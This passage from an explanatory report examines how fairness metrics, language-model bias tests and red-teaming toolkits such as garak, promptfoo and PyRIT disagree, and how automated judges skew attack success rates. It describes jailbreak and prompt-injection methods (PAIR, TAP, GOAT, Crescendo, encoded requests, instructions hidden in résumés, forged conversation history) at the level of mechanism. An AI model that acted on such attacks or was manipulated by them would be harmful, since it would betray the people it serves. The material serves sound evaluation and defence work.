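Bell and colleagues also tested 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets, using a program to search for a selection of people that would pass all three metrics. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where the base rates for women and men differed by 3.3 points, the program found a solution whatever share of people it had to select. It found none for a German exam in Ukraine, where the rates for rural and urban pupils differed by 18.4 points, or for an exam in Ukrainian, where the rates for girls and boys differed by only 6.4 points.

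The Ukrainian exam shows why a rule of thumb based on percentage points can mislead. The base rates were about 4% for girls and 11% for boys, so the odds were 2.7 times as high for boys. For COMPAS, the base rates were 12 points apart, but the odds were only 1.6 times as high for one group as for the other. A company that hires for jobs few applicants can do should expect fairness metrics to conflict more than the difference in base rates suggests.

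The experiment was also easier than a company's task, because the program had everyone's true outcome when it made its selection. The experiment showed that a fair selection existed, but a model with only application forms may be unable to find it.

### Whether a few metrics are enough

Many of a toolkit's metrics might be near-duplicates. In *Fair Enough*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) tested this with 30 metrics from AIF360 and seven datasets, including COMPAS, German credit records and the Titanic passenger list. Twenty-six of the metrics assess a model's decisions, and four assess only the data. For each dataset, the researchers trained an ordinary classifier and two versions designed to reduce bias, and repeated this on 25 splits of the data. They counted a result as fair if it was between −0.1 and 0.1 for metrics that measure a difference, or between 0.8 and 1.2 for those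 that measure a ratio.

The 26 decision metrics often contradicted each other. On data about students' grades, 23% of them indicated unfairness, compared with 50% on a bank's marketing data, 54% on COMPAS and 77% on the Titanic data. Methods for reducing bias did not make the metrics agree. On a set of census incomes, one method moved 13 metrics closer to their ideal values and 13 further away.

These figures probably overstate the conflict. Six of the metrics have such small values that they rarely leave the "fair" range, and on COMPAS four of them were about 0.002. Another metric, the overall selection rate, does not compare groups. The study gave it an ideal value of 0, which would mean that the fairest model selects nobody, and it came out as unfair every time.

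The researchers then grouped metrics that rose and fell together across the splits. The 26 decision metrics formed seven clusters and the four data metrics formed three. In most clusters, most verdicts agreed. The researchers recommended deciding what kind of fairness matters, then testing one metric from the matching cluster.

This advice helps deployers avoid duplicate metrics, but they still have to choose between clusters that disagree. On COMPAS, both metrics in the cluster based on false discoveries (one minus precision) gave a result of "fair", while all eight in the cluster containing error rates and selection rates gave "unfair". Northpointe and ProPublica had the same dispute. A company would miss this conflict if it picked its preferred cluster first instead of testing a metric from each.

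Metrics in the same cluster can also disagree. On the student data, the difference in selection rates counted as fair but their ratio counted as unfair. The software calculates both from the same two numbers, so the disagreement comes entirely from the thresholds for fairness.

More seriously, metrics that are correlated on seven datasets can diverge on the eighth. The large cluster contains both error-rate and selection-rate metrics, which led to opposite conclusions about the hiring model at the start of this section. This also happens with real data. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary models to predict employment from US census records. Between women and men, the gap in selection rates averaged 0.60 percentage points and the gap in true positive rates 0.90, but the equalized odds gap was 10.77. Almost all of the equalized odds gap must have come from false positives.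 An analyst who used the selection rate to represent the whole cluster would have missed this disparity.

The clusters support one of the earlier criticisms of AIF360. Its average odds difference, in which two gaps can cancel each other out, fell into the same cluster as the selection-rate metrics, while the version that uses absolute gaps fell into a different cluster.

Majumder and colleagues acknowledged that the clusters depend on their choice of models, similarity measure and cutoff, and that testing one metric per cluster is somewhat risky. The cutoff was fairly loose, since an average correlation of about 0.5 could be enough to join two sets of metrics. A company could use the clusters to shorten a long report, but it should still check at least the selection rate, both error rates and precision, which can all be calculated from the four counts with almost no extra work.

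### How data preparation changes the verdict

Before any toolkit calculates a metric, someone has to decide which records to keep and how to define the groups. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, studied these decisions in 142 publications. Of the papers that used COMPAS, 59 gave enough detail to show how they handled its six racial categories. One kept the data as it was, 38 discarded some groups, and 20 merged groups, leaving 53 papers with just two groups. The other 58 papers could not have detected a problem specific to Asian or Native American defendants.

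Simson and colleagues measured the effect of such choices using data from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing. Nine papers had prepared this dataset in seven ways. The papers differed in which version of the file they used, whether they compared customers by age, job or marital status, and where they drew the line between young and old. The researchers trained 13 models on each of the seven preparations and ranked them separately by predictive performance and by equalized odds difference.

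The performance rankings were similar across the versions, with an average correlation of 0.747, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation between fairness rankings was 0.04. In one case, the second-fairest model on one version was the second-least fair on another. A company choosing a model for its fairness could have picked almost any of the 13, depending on which paper's preparation it copied.

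Part of this is a disagreement over values, because a model can treat age groups equally and marital groups unequally. The choice of file version or age cutoff is harder to defend as a value judgment, and the average of 0.04 does not separate the two effects. The best and worst models were also only 0.10 apart on fairness on average, so small changes could easily reorder them.

Sometimes the group labels are wrong, which no fairness metric can detect. Simson and colleagues found that 10 of 22 papers using the German credit data claimed to extract applicants' sex from it, although the dataset does not contain the information needed to do so. Majumder and colleagues compared men and women in the same data, so their results for that dataset are doubtful.

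One remedy is to try every defensible way of preparing the data and report all the results. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) calls this a multiverse analysis and applies it to choices about evaluation as well as preparation. If the hiring company had two reasonable ways to handle incomplete applications, three age cutoffs and two ways to group ethnic categories, it would get 12 scores instead of one. If 11 showed a large gap, publishing only the twelfth would look like cherry-picking. The analysis shows whether the conclusion depends on a choice that nobody thought about, but it does not determine which of the 12 scores is right.

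### Rival estimates of the same quantity

Measurement disagreements are easiest to see when a model predicts an amount, such as a starting salary. Demographic parity then requires the whole distribution of predicted salaries to be the same for each group, because equal averages could hide a difference at the top or bottom. Software can measure parity in yes-or-no decisions by counting them, but it has to approximate the difference between salary distributions, and researchers have proposed several ways to do so.

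In *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024) compared four approximations of demographic parity and two of equalized odds. They trained 22 models for each of three tasks: predicting law students' grades, violent crime rates and insurance costs. Two methods that measure the same thing well should score a task's 22 models in a similar pattern.

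Two of the demographic parity methods had correlations of at least 0.90 with each other on every task. One divides the predictions into many small classes, and the other compares the cumulative distribution of predictions in each group. A third method trains a classifier to estimate how strongly a prediction reveals a person's group. Its correlation with the method that uses small classes was 0.88 for grades, 0.54 for crime and 0.38 for insurance.

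The two equalized odds methods correlated at 0.83, 0.50 and −0.31 on the same tasks. With only 22 models, −0.31 is not statistically significant, so it suggests unrelated rankings more than reversed ones. Even so, a company comparing this year's pricing model with last year's could conclude that the new model is fairer or less fair, depending on the method.

The demographic parity methods are all meant to detect whether predictions depend on the group, but even in theory they can give different weight to a large difference among a few people and a small difference among many. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect different choices about which differences matter most.

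*A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) provides a cleaner test because it keeps the general approach of the classifier-based method and changes only the estimation technique. On artificial data, the rank correlation between two of the techniques fell from 0.82 to 0.02 as the data changed, and for another pair it fell from 0.73 to −0.24. The true level of unfairness is known for artificial data, so the estimates can be checked against it. In one comparison, the average correlation between the estimates and the truth fell from 0.87 to 0.57. The techniques were therefore becoming less accurate as well as less consistent with each other, and no set of values would justify preferring the less accurate estimate.

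### Bias tests for language models

Both kinds of disagreement are worse for language models, because there is no agreed equivalent of the four counts. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models with three common methods. The first was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal stereotypes. The second used a language model to judge answers to provocative questions. The third compared how positive a model's text was when only the nationality or gender in the prompt changed. The researchers used the same nationalities in all three so that the methods would be comparable.

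The rankings still differed. For bias by nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second with the judge and third on positivity. For gender, Flan-T5-XL came first with the judge and last on positivity.

Some of these differences look like measurement errors. One BBQ question describes a British guest who was rude at a party and asks who "is a rude guest". Llama replied that the question was not answerable, which BBQ marks as wrong, although being cautious about judging someone's character from one evening is not good evidence of bias. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, also gave some odd verdicts. It passed Flan's answer to why men are obsessed with sports, "They are competitive", but failed a Llama model's longer answer about social and historical factors. The judge was also one of the five models being ranked. The study was small and included no statistical test of agreement, but its examples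 show how a score can depend on something other than bias.

Results from two studies may not be comparable even if both use BBQ. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers have calculated BBQ bias scores with different formulas, so a difference between published results may come from the formulas rather than the models.

The largest comparison, *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026), rebuilt ten bias tests and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, to look for gender bias about occupations. Eight tests detected bias. The other two, including BBQ, found almost none because the models nearly always gave neutral answers.

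The eight tests did not agree on which models were most biased. Their agreement was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), no better than chance. For example, Mistral Large showed the strongest stereotyping of any model, 0.83, on a test of which occupation a pronoun refers to. But it scored 0.00, the least biased result, on a test that made models choose between two equally good candidates.

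Poor measurement explains some of the disagreement. When Guey and colleagues split each test's questions in half, only two tests ranked the models even moderately consistently across the halves, excluding results that a single unusual model could explain. The tests had only 12 to 40 questions each, and the models were similar. Adding six older or smaller models made some tests more consistent, but the tests still did not agree with each other. The researchers concluded that the tests probably measure different things. However, they had not run their two most consistent tests on the added models, so this evidence is incomplete.

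The change in the direction of the bias is more persuasive. Models tended to favour women when they had to choose between equal candidates, but tended to follow gender stereotypes when they wrote freely about people. The researchers found a similar split for social class, where models forced to choose picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions but still leaned towards stereotypes in free writing. The pattern did not hold for age. Still, a model that favours women when choosing and stereotypes them when writing has two different problems, and testing it with more questions would not reduce them to one score.

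Deployers therefore need a test that matches how they use the model. A company should test the model's choices if it uses the model to choose between candidates, and its writing if it uses the model to write job advertisements. A buyer who looked only at Mistral Large's results on the hiring test would have missed the stereotypes that appeared in the pronoun test.

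## Which attacks red-teaming toolkits run, and which they omit

Red-teaming can also mislead a deployer if the test does not match how the deployer uses the system. The careers chatbot might resist every attack in a toolkit's library and still reveal one applicant's address to another, because none of the attacks included a request for an address. The problems a scan can find depend on where its attacks come from and which ones run by default.

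### How toolkits produce attacks

The simplest source of attacks is a fixed set of prompts, which the toolkit stores and sends unchanged. Many are jailbreaks, which are meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. Others disguise a request by encoding it, or hide an instruction in a document that the model is asked to summarize or translate. Garak also has modules called "buffs" that paraphrase, encode or translate its stored prompts, but none run by default, according to its October 2026 command reference.

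A toolkit can have a second language model write the attacks. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a common method, the attacking model receives a goal and writes a prompt. The target model answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacking model uses the score to revise the prompt. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) develops several lines of attack at once and drops the weak ones.

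Some attacks need a whole conversation. The "foot in the door" probe in garak starts with a safe request and makes each following request slightly more harmful, so the target has already complied with something similar before it receives the harmful one. GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester), which Meta researchers introduced in 2024, is more flexible because before each message its attacking model notes how the target responded and picks a strategy, such as role play or a hypothetical scenario. Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues argued in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2025) that most automated methods do not represent the way ordinary users exploit conversations. Promptfoo's *GOAT Technique for Jailbreaking LLMs* gives success rates of 97% against Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4-Turbo with ten tries at each goal, though both models are now old.

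Multi-turn attacks do not always need an attacking model. Giskard, a company that sells a platform for testing AI agents, has a probe that invents an earlier conversation in which the target went along with similar requests. Giskard's *Harmful Content Generation* says that only the last reply comes from the target. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, offers both scripted and model-written attacks. Its developers say that scripted attacks are usually cheaper, while an attacking model can adapt to the target, and they suggest starting with one of each.

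Their version of Crescendo, an attack that gradually leads the target towards harmful content, also rewinds the conversation whenever the target refuses. A visitor to the careers page may be unable to do that, so a successful Crescendo attack could overstate the danger for some deployers.

### What garak runs by default

A 2025 list in NVIDIA's *probe reference* contains about 155 garak probes and marks roughly half of them as defaults. Leaving out the rest matters less than their number suggests, because about 25 are longer versions of default probes and many others are old jailbreaks. The omissions are more serious in particular areas.

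| Area | Runs by default | Off by default |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Mostly English, plus a few tasks involving French or Chinese | Translation of the prompts into the target's language |
| Images and audio | Nothing | Jailbreaks that use an image or a recording |
| Retrieved documents | Instructions hidden in résumés, reports and legal text | Longer versions of the same tests |
| Tool-using agents | No dedicated probe | A probe that attacks each of the agent's tools |
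| Bias | Slurs, bullying and sexualization | Prompts about discrimination and hate |
| Privacy | Recall of books and news articles; leaks through web links | Longer versions of the recall tests |

The garak library has grown since 2025, but its current pages still list the *visual jailbreak*, multi-turn and agent probes as inactive.

The résumé test is useful to a company that hires people, because an applicant could hide a sentence in a résumé telling a language model to recommend them. A default scan covers this kind of attack. The privacy tests are less useful because most of them check whether the model can recite text from its training data, such as *Harry Potter* or newspaper articles, and don't test whether the chatbot would disclose another candidate's file.

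Bias gets little attention partly because garak's developers see their tool as a security scanner. In explaining how they rank probes, they write that making models say rude things "is not an attribute of security", although it can carry financial and reputational risks. The discrimination prompts were in the lowest of the four ranks in 2025. That ranking is reasonable for a security tool, but a deployer who expects a general safety test could easily miss it.

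Top-ranked probes in garak do not always run by default. Garak's page for GOAT puts that probe in the top rank, but it is inactive by default, presumably because it needs a second model. The agent probe is in the third rank, and according to garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, the overall score includes only the top two. A user who turned on the agent probe and found a serious weakness would therefore see no change in that score.

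Another default affects what the scan tests. If the company connects garak to the finished chatbot, the scan tests the model with the company's own instructions and filters in place. If it connects garak to the underlying model, the settings in garak's configuration guide supply a placeholder instruction that describes the target only as an AI model. The results then apply to a model without the company's rules about pay, deadlines and applicants' data.

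Companies that package garak can change its coverage too. Red Hat's version translates prompts into other languages unless the user turns this off, according to Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model safety with automated risk assessment*. Two companies could therefore both report a garak scan even if only one tested whether its chatbot's safety rules hold in other languages.

A long scan can still leave these gaps. The default configuration in NVIDIA's packaged version of garak sends about 29,000 requests, according to NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*. By default, garak displays a warning that the run might not be very thorough.

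### What the other toolkits cover

Promptfoo instead reads the application's instructions and generates attacks to suit them, as Webster describes in *Promptfoo vs Garak*. For an HR chatbot, these might include a request for colleagues' salaries or a message from someone posing as the chief executive. Such attacks are much more relevant to the careers chatbot than a test of whether it can reproduce text from a novel.

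Webster co-founded promptfoo, and the comparison favours it. It describes garak as limited to single-turn attacks, but garak can now run multi-turn attacks, although most of its default scan is still single-turn. The comparison also lists promptfoo tests for problems with retrieved documents other than hidden instructions, such as users obtaining documents they have no permission to see and attackers corrupting the chatbot's knowledge base. For agents, it lists tests that try to plant false memories and tamper with the data sent to other software. These risks are real, but the comparison does not report how often promptfoo's tests detect them.

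Some of promptfoo's attacks also depend on an outside service. In January 2025, its version of GOAT ran only with a connection to promptfoo's servers. A deployer whose rules forbid sending test conversations to another company could not have used it.

Giskard's commercial platform includes injection probes that use invisible characters, scrambled versions of harmful requests and forged reasoning that appears to approve a request, according to Giskard's *Prompt Injection*. Other probes concern copyright and weapons, and an older version of Giskard's *Harmful Content Generation* lists one meant to draw out stereotypes and discriminatory statements. Giskard's free library may not include all the probes on the paid platform.

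PyRIT's coverage depends more on its operator. In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) count nine attack methods in PyRIT and 19 in DeepTeam, another open-source framework. They list both as text-only, with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. They count 37 methods in their own framework, OpenRT, which also supports images. They included only methods from peer-reviewed papers and treated variants as one method, which suits a framework built from research papers. If a toolkit had many practical ways of rewording a prompt, they would add little to its total. The count also doesn't show which harms each toolkit tests for.

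Meta's CyberSecEval is a more specialized set of tests that check, for example, whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks. It suits a company choosing a coding assistant. A good result for the careers chatbot would provide little evidence about privacy and none about whether it gives everyone equally good advice.

### How a fixed set ages

New models trained to resist published jailbreaks may learn to recognize the familiar wording but still be vulnerable to new versions of the same trick. Results on a fixed set of jailbreaks can then improve each year even if the models are no safer against new ones.

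Wang and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Fixed templates often had success rates below 20% against the strongest models, while two adaptive methods, EvoSynth and X-Teaming, could exceed 90% even against advanced models. Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 were more vulnerable to the simpler attacks.

This is only indirect evidence of ageing. An adaptive attack is adjusted after failed attempts, so it would probably have outperformed a fixed prompt even when the prompt was new. A better test would run old prompts against successive versions of a model and compare the results with those of newly written prompts of the same kind.

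Garak replays some attacks that an algorithm generated earlier. In the 2025 list, it ran stored copies of TAP and two other generated attacks by default, but not the live versions. Replaying saves time and computing power, but a stored TAP attack cannot respond to the target's answers, as the method was designed to do. The default scan did include one live attack, in which a model tries to provoke toxic language.

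Old attacks can also become more effective. In an example from NVIDIA, ChatGPT was much more vulnerable to encoded requests than an older GPT-3 model, text-babbage-001, probably because a model has to understand an encoding before it can follow instructions written in it. The older model was vulnerable only to MIME and quoted-printable encoding. Their probes were the only two of garak's 15 encoding probes that did not run by default in 2025, so a scan with those defaults would have missed both weaknesses.

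Fixed sets remain useful for checking whether a change has broken something. If the company updates its chatbot and an attack that used to fail now succeeds, the update is a likely cause. With newly generated attacks, the attacker might instead have written a better prompt.

### What a generated set depends on

The strength of a generated attack depends on the model that writes it. Garak's default attacker for GOAT is a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, its "foot in the door" probe uses Mixtral 8x22B from 2024, and its agent probe uses gpt-oss-120b. A stronger attacker might still succeed against a target that resists the small Qwen model. Garak's developers recommend using different models as attacker, target and judge, because a scan that uses one model for several roles may miss successful attacks.

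Attacker models sometimes refuse to generate attacks because they have safety training too. A team that overlooks this could mistake the attacker's refusals for the target's resistance.

The attacks also depend on what the user tells the toolkit. For garak's agent probe, the user describes the agent's purpose and tools. The attacking model then looks for weaknesses in each tool and makes up to five attempts per tool. If the user leaves out the list of tools, the probe asks the agent what tools it has. If the agent then fails to mention that it can access applicants' files, for example, the probe probably won't attack that access.

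Promptfoo's approach has a similar weakness. If the company describes its chatbot as a source of information about pay and deadlines, the attacking model may lack any indication that the chatbot can also look up applications. A fixed set of attacks would not be tailored to that ability either, but it would stay the same regardless of the description.

### An experiment that changed only the instructions

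Until recently, there was little evidence on how much the wording of such instructions matters. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 earlier examples of red-teaming, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions in these examples varied along 13 dimensions, including length, expertise required and time allowed. Their length ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some never defined harm, while others gave criteria for each category.

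The researchers then experimented with instructions from five real exercises run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set of instructions to target harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm, at three levels of detail: a broad domain, a narrower type of harm within it, or one specific example. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and instructions for making a particular poison.

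This produced 45 versions. The same attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks for each version and refined them with PAIR. Running them against five target models (three Mistral models, GLM-4.7-Flash itself and the larger GLM-5.2) gave 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results. One judge scored all the answers.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
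| Level of detail about the risk | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four features had statistically significant effects. Length was the strongest predictor, and short instructions did better than long ones after adjusting for the other factors. The researchers suggest that short instructions leave the attacking model free to draw on its training and long ones give it plenty of material, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. They explain the difference between examples and definitions by suggesting that an example gives the model something to imitate, while a definition may trigger a refusal. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

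The averages for level of detail hide differences between harms. For autonomy, the success rate fell steadily from 19.2% with broad instructions to 15.3% with specific ones, and for physical harm it fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. The rate for psychological harm was the only one to rebound, falling from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rising to 22.7%. Some individual targets showed larger drops. On GLM-5.2, the rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to about 5% with more detailed ones, and on Mistral-7B-v0.1 the rate for autonomy fell from 23.8% to 9.7% with specific ones.

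Broad instructions let the attacking model produce whichever harm is easiest, so a higher success rate may not mean the test is better at finding a particular danger. A company worried that its chatbot will leak applicants' addresses would learn more from a few failed attempts to obtain one than from many successful attempts to make the chatbot swear.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. Both features came with the original five sets of instructions, and the researchers did not add or remove them separately. The comparison is therefore between the instructions of a few organizations, which differ in many other ways. Length has a similar problem, because the researchers measured it after the rewriting instead of assigning it. They deliberately varied only the type of harm and the level of detail.

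Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with an unnamed frontier model. When they added it as a sixth target, the four effects kept the same directions, although the result for definitions was borderline (p = 0.050). For the frontier model alone, detail, examples and definitions had significant effects. Length, the strongest effect in the main experiment, was not significant (p = 0.33), so a company testing a leading model should not rely on it.

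They also used a version of the frontier model to rewrite the instructions and write the attacks. Success rates rose overall, which supports the point that results depend on the attacker. Detail and length still had significant effects. In the main test, examples and definitions had significant effects only after the researchers stopped adjusting for which of the five sets of instructions each attack came from. Without that adjustment, the analysis treats thousands of attacks from the same few sources as independent evidence, so I would not call this a strong replication of those two effects.

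Feffer and colleagues argue that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of target. In the main experiment, a typical change in the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target. But the five targets were fairly similar. Adding the frontier model raises the factor for targets to about 5.7, so the choice of target can matter far more than the instructions. The four features together explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes.

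They also call a success rate "uninterpretable" without the instructions. That is too strong when comparing 5% with 70%, but about right when comparing 15% with 20%, because different instructions alone could produce that gap. The study did not test promptfoo or the other toolkits. But the description a user types into one of them serves a similar purpose to these instructions, so a deployer should keep it with the results.

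### Why more attacks need not cover more risks

An attack combines a technique, such as role play, with a behaviour it tries to provoke, such as revealing private data. If a company uses ten techniques to try to make its chatbot produce a slur, it runs ten attacks but tests for only one risk. It could test for five risks with the same number of attacks by using two techniques for each.

Garak's 2025 defaults included 13 probes that used different encodings to make the model output a forbidden text, and eight that tested whether it could recall published writing. These 21 probes made up more than a quarter of the defaults but covered only two kinds of weakness. Similarly, OpenRT's 37 methods are different ways of obtaining harmful answers, and the risks they cover depend on the set of harmful requests.

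Extra techniques can still reveal a risk that others miss. Wang and colleagues found that attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded only 1.5% of the time with RedQueen, a multi-turn method, but 90.5% of the time with X-Teaming. A company that had used only RedQueen would have thought the model very safe. Adding techniques lets a toolkit test each risk more thoroughly, but it needs more behaviours to test a wider range of risks.

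Garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a feature that separates attack techniques from the behaviours they try to elicit. It can try one technique on many behaviours and produce a grid of the combinations it ran. An empty column would show a deployer that nobody had tested a behaviour, which is hard to see in a long list of probes. The feature also lets deployers check what the target does without any attack, because a jailbreak achieves nothing if the model would have answered anyway. The feature was still experimental and incomplete in July 2026, and its list of behaviours comes largely from published research, so it may omit some that concern a particular company.

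### Ready-made suites and tailored tests

A broad ready-made suite is most useful to a company that does not know where to start. It can find problems nobody there would have thought of, such as instructions written in invisible characters, and it costs little beyond computing time. Its maintainers can add new attacks for all users at once. Companies that run the same version with the same settings can also compare results, which is difficult if each writes its own tests.

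The main argument for tailored tests is that a harmful answer in one setting can be acceptable in another. A chatbot for doctors should discuss drug doses that a careers chatbot has no reason to mention. Garak's creators write in a summary in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* that a security weakness in one context may not be an issue in another. Tailored tests also cover the company's own data and permissions, which no public attack library can cover. But the people who write these tests may share the blind spots of the people who built the chatbot.

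For most deployers, it makes sense to run a broad suite first and then write tests for the few failures that would do the most damage. The careers company might begin with attempts to obtain another applicant's details or to change an application, and with questions in the languages its applicants speak. It may not need a second toolkit for this, because GOAT in garak accepts the user's own goals, although it normally takes five at random from a public list of harmful requests. Adding even one goal replaces the public list unless the user also changes a separate setting, so a company that added a test for leaked addresses could unknowingly turn off the standard tests.

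## How attack success is judged and counted

A red-teaming scan can produce tens of thousands of answers, according to garak's *Understanding detectors*. People read very few of them, so an automated judge decides which attacks worked. Both the judge's mistakes and the way the toolkit counts repeated attempts affect the attack success rate (ASR).

### What each kind of judge can detect

String-matching judges search an answer for particular words or patterns. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) reports that PyRIT's earliest judges looked for a leaked password, or for the word "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. String matching works well when a company knows which text would count as a failure. The careers company could put a fictional applicant in its test data and search every answer for that person's address. The judge would miss the address only if the chatbot altered it, for example by spelling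 out the house number.

Searching for refusals is less reliable because a model can refuse in many ways. If the list of refusal phrases contains only apologies, the judge will count "That information is confidential" as a successful attack. An English list could cause the same mistake when a model refuses in Polish.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to separate harmful answers from harmless ones. A common one comes from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on a new jailbreaking method, notes that this classifier receives the request and the answer but not the wording of the attack. Trained classifiers can flag harmless answers that resemble the harmful ones in their training data.

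A language-model judge is a general chat model given written grading instructions, and its input varies. In *TRAP*, GPT-5.2 and Claude received the attack prompt as well as the goal and the answer, while another judge's grading instructions covered only the goal and the answer. The attack prompt can help a judge interpret an encoded or fictional answer, but it may also contain text that misleads the judge. Song writes that PyRIT's language-model judges sometimes flagged answers that were off-topic or merely sounded dangerous, and missed harmful content surrounded by disclaimers and polite phrases.

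None of these judges can tell from the text alone whether an address belongs to a real applicant or the chatbot made it up.

Many language-model judges give a score from 1 to 5, so somebody has to choose a cutoff. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) treats anything from 3 upwards as harmful, which includes partial answers full of warnings. The jailbreaking paper *RedDarwin* (2026) counts only a 5 as a success. The judges published with PAIR and TAP also count only the top rating. *TRAP* reports that these judges give the lowest rating when the software cannot read a reply from the judge, so a malfunctioning judge would make the target model look safer.

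### Which judges the toolkits use

In garak 0.13.2, 82% of the built-in judges used fixed rules such as string matching, and the rest used models, according to *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026). PyRIT now relies mainly on language-model judges, though the user can choose others. Promptfoo and Giskard also use mostly language-model judges.

Two language-model judges can still measure different things. The reference pages for garak describe a "Refusal" judge, which checks whether the model refused, and a "Jailbreak" judge, which checks whether the answer contains harmful content that achieves the attacker's goal. Suppose someone asks the careers chatbot for an applicant's address and it replies with general remarks about data protection. The chatbot has neither refused nor leaked anything, so a judge that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack would misclassify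 the reply.

Erez and colleagues tested how much garak's default judges affect its results. They ran 25 attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 prompt-answer pairs. They gave the same pairs to the default judges and to a language model, Grok 4.1, with general grading instructions. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the answers in six categories.

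To estimate which judge was right, the researchers used GPT-5.2 as a reference. In the 22 categories, the default judges matched the reference 72% of the time, and Grok matched it 89% of the time. The reference matched 93% of 200 human labels, all from the paper's first author. Since the reference is also a language model with general instructions, it may make some of the same mistakes as Grok, so Grok's real advantage could be smaller.

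The defaults did better in four categories, including one that tests whether a model can recite published writing (88% against 79%), where a string-matching judge can search for the exact text. At the other extreme, the default judge for misleading claims matched the reference only 2% of the time. Random guessing would have done far better, so the two judges probably used different definitions of success.

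Better judging was fairly cheap in this experiment. Replacing every default judge with Grok added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $14. Replacing only the worst ones added $1.66 and brought accuracy to 88.6%.

garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* rates 38 judges, tested by January 2026 against answers labelled partly by people and partly by language models, from "excellent" to "critical". It notes that a low score may not mean a string-matching judge is faulty. For example, a judge that checks for the marker "[DAN]", which one family of jailbreaks tells the model to print, works as designed even if it misses a harmful answer without the marker, but a deployer relying on that judge would still miss the harmful answer.

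### How judge errors change the ASR

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked when it makes sense to compare two ASRs. Their argument starts from error rates, as did Chouldechova's proof of the impossibility result for fairness metrics described earlier.

The researchers distinguish the attack success rate (ASR) a company wants to know from the one its test measures. To define the true rate, the company must first specify what counts as success, which attack goals matter and how common they are, and what the attacker can do. The test only estimates this rate, using a judge to stand in for the definition of success and a list of prompts to stand in for the goals. Two measured ASRs are comparable if their true rates are comparable and each ASR measures its true rate accurately.

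Let *a* be the true success rate, and let TPR and FPR be the judge's true and false positive rates. A share *a* of the answers are real successes, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. The remaining share, 1 − *a*, are failed attacks, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives:

expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

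| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's true positive rate | 90% | 76% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 30% | 16% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Real successes flagged, per 100 answers | 45 | 38 |
| Failed attacks flagged, per 100 answers | 15 | 8 |
| Expected ASR | 60% | 46% |

A buyer would conclude that system B is safer, although the two systems are equally vulnerable. Testing more answers would only make the buyer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

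The same thing can happen with real judges. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* compares PyRIT's judges with human labels on several hundred answers. One judge checks for refusals and counts every other answer as a success. It is 83% accurate and detects 96% of real successes. Another directly assesses whether the attack achieved its goal. It is 81% accurate but detects only 70% of real successes. The published figures imply an ASR of about 61% with the first judge and 38% with the second on the same answers, compared with 48% based on the human labels.

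A judge's error rates might differ between systems for several reasons. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake that was rare with other models. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to the prompt, which may also cause errors by producing garbled answers that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

Changing the judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. In one published comparison, the attack success rate under a rule-based judge was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

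False positives matter most when a system rarely fails. Suppose 2% of attacks on the careers chatbot really succeed, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. The expected ASR is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 98%, or 11.6%. About five in six of the reported successes would be false alarms.

### Correcting the rate

A company that knows its judge's error rates can run the formula backwards:

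*a* = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

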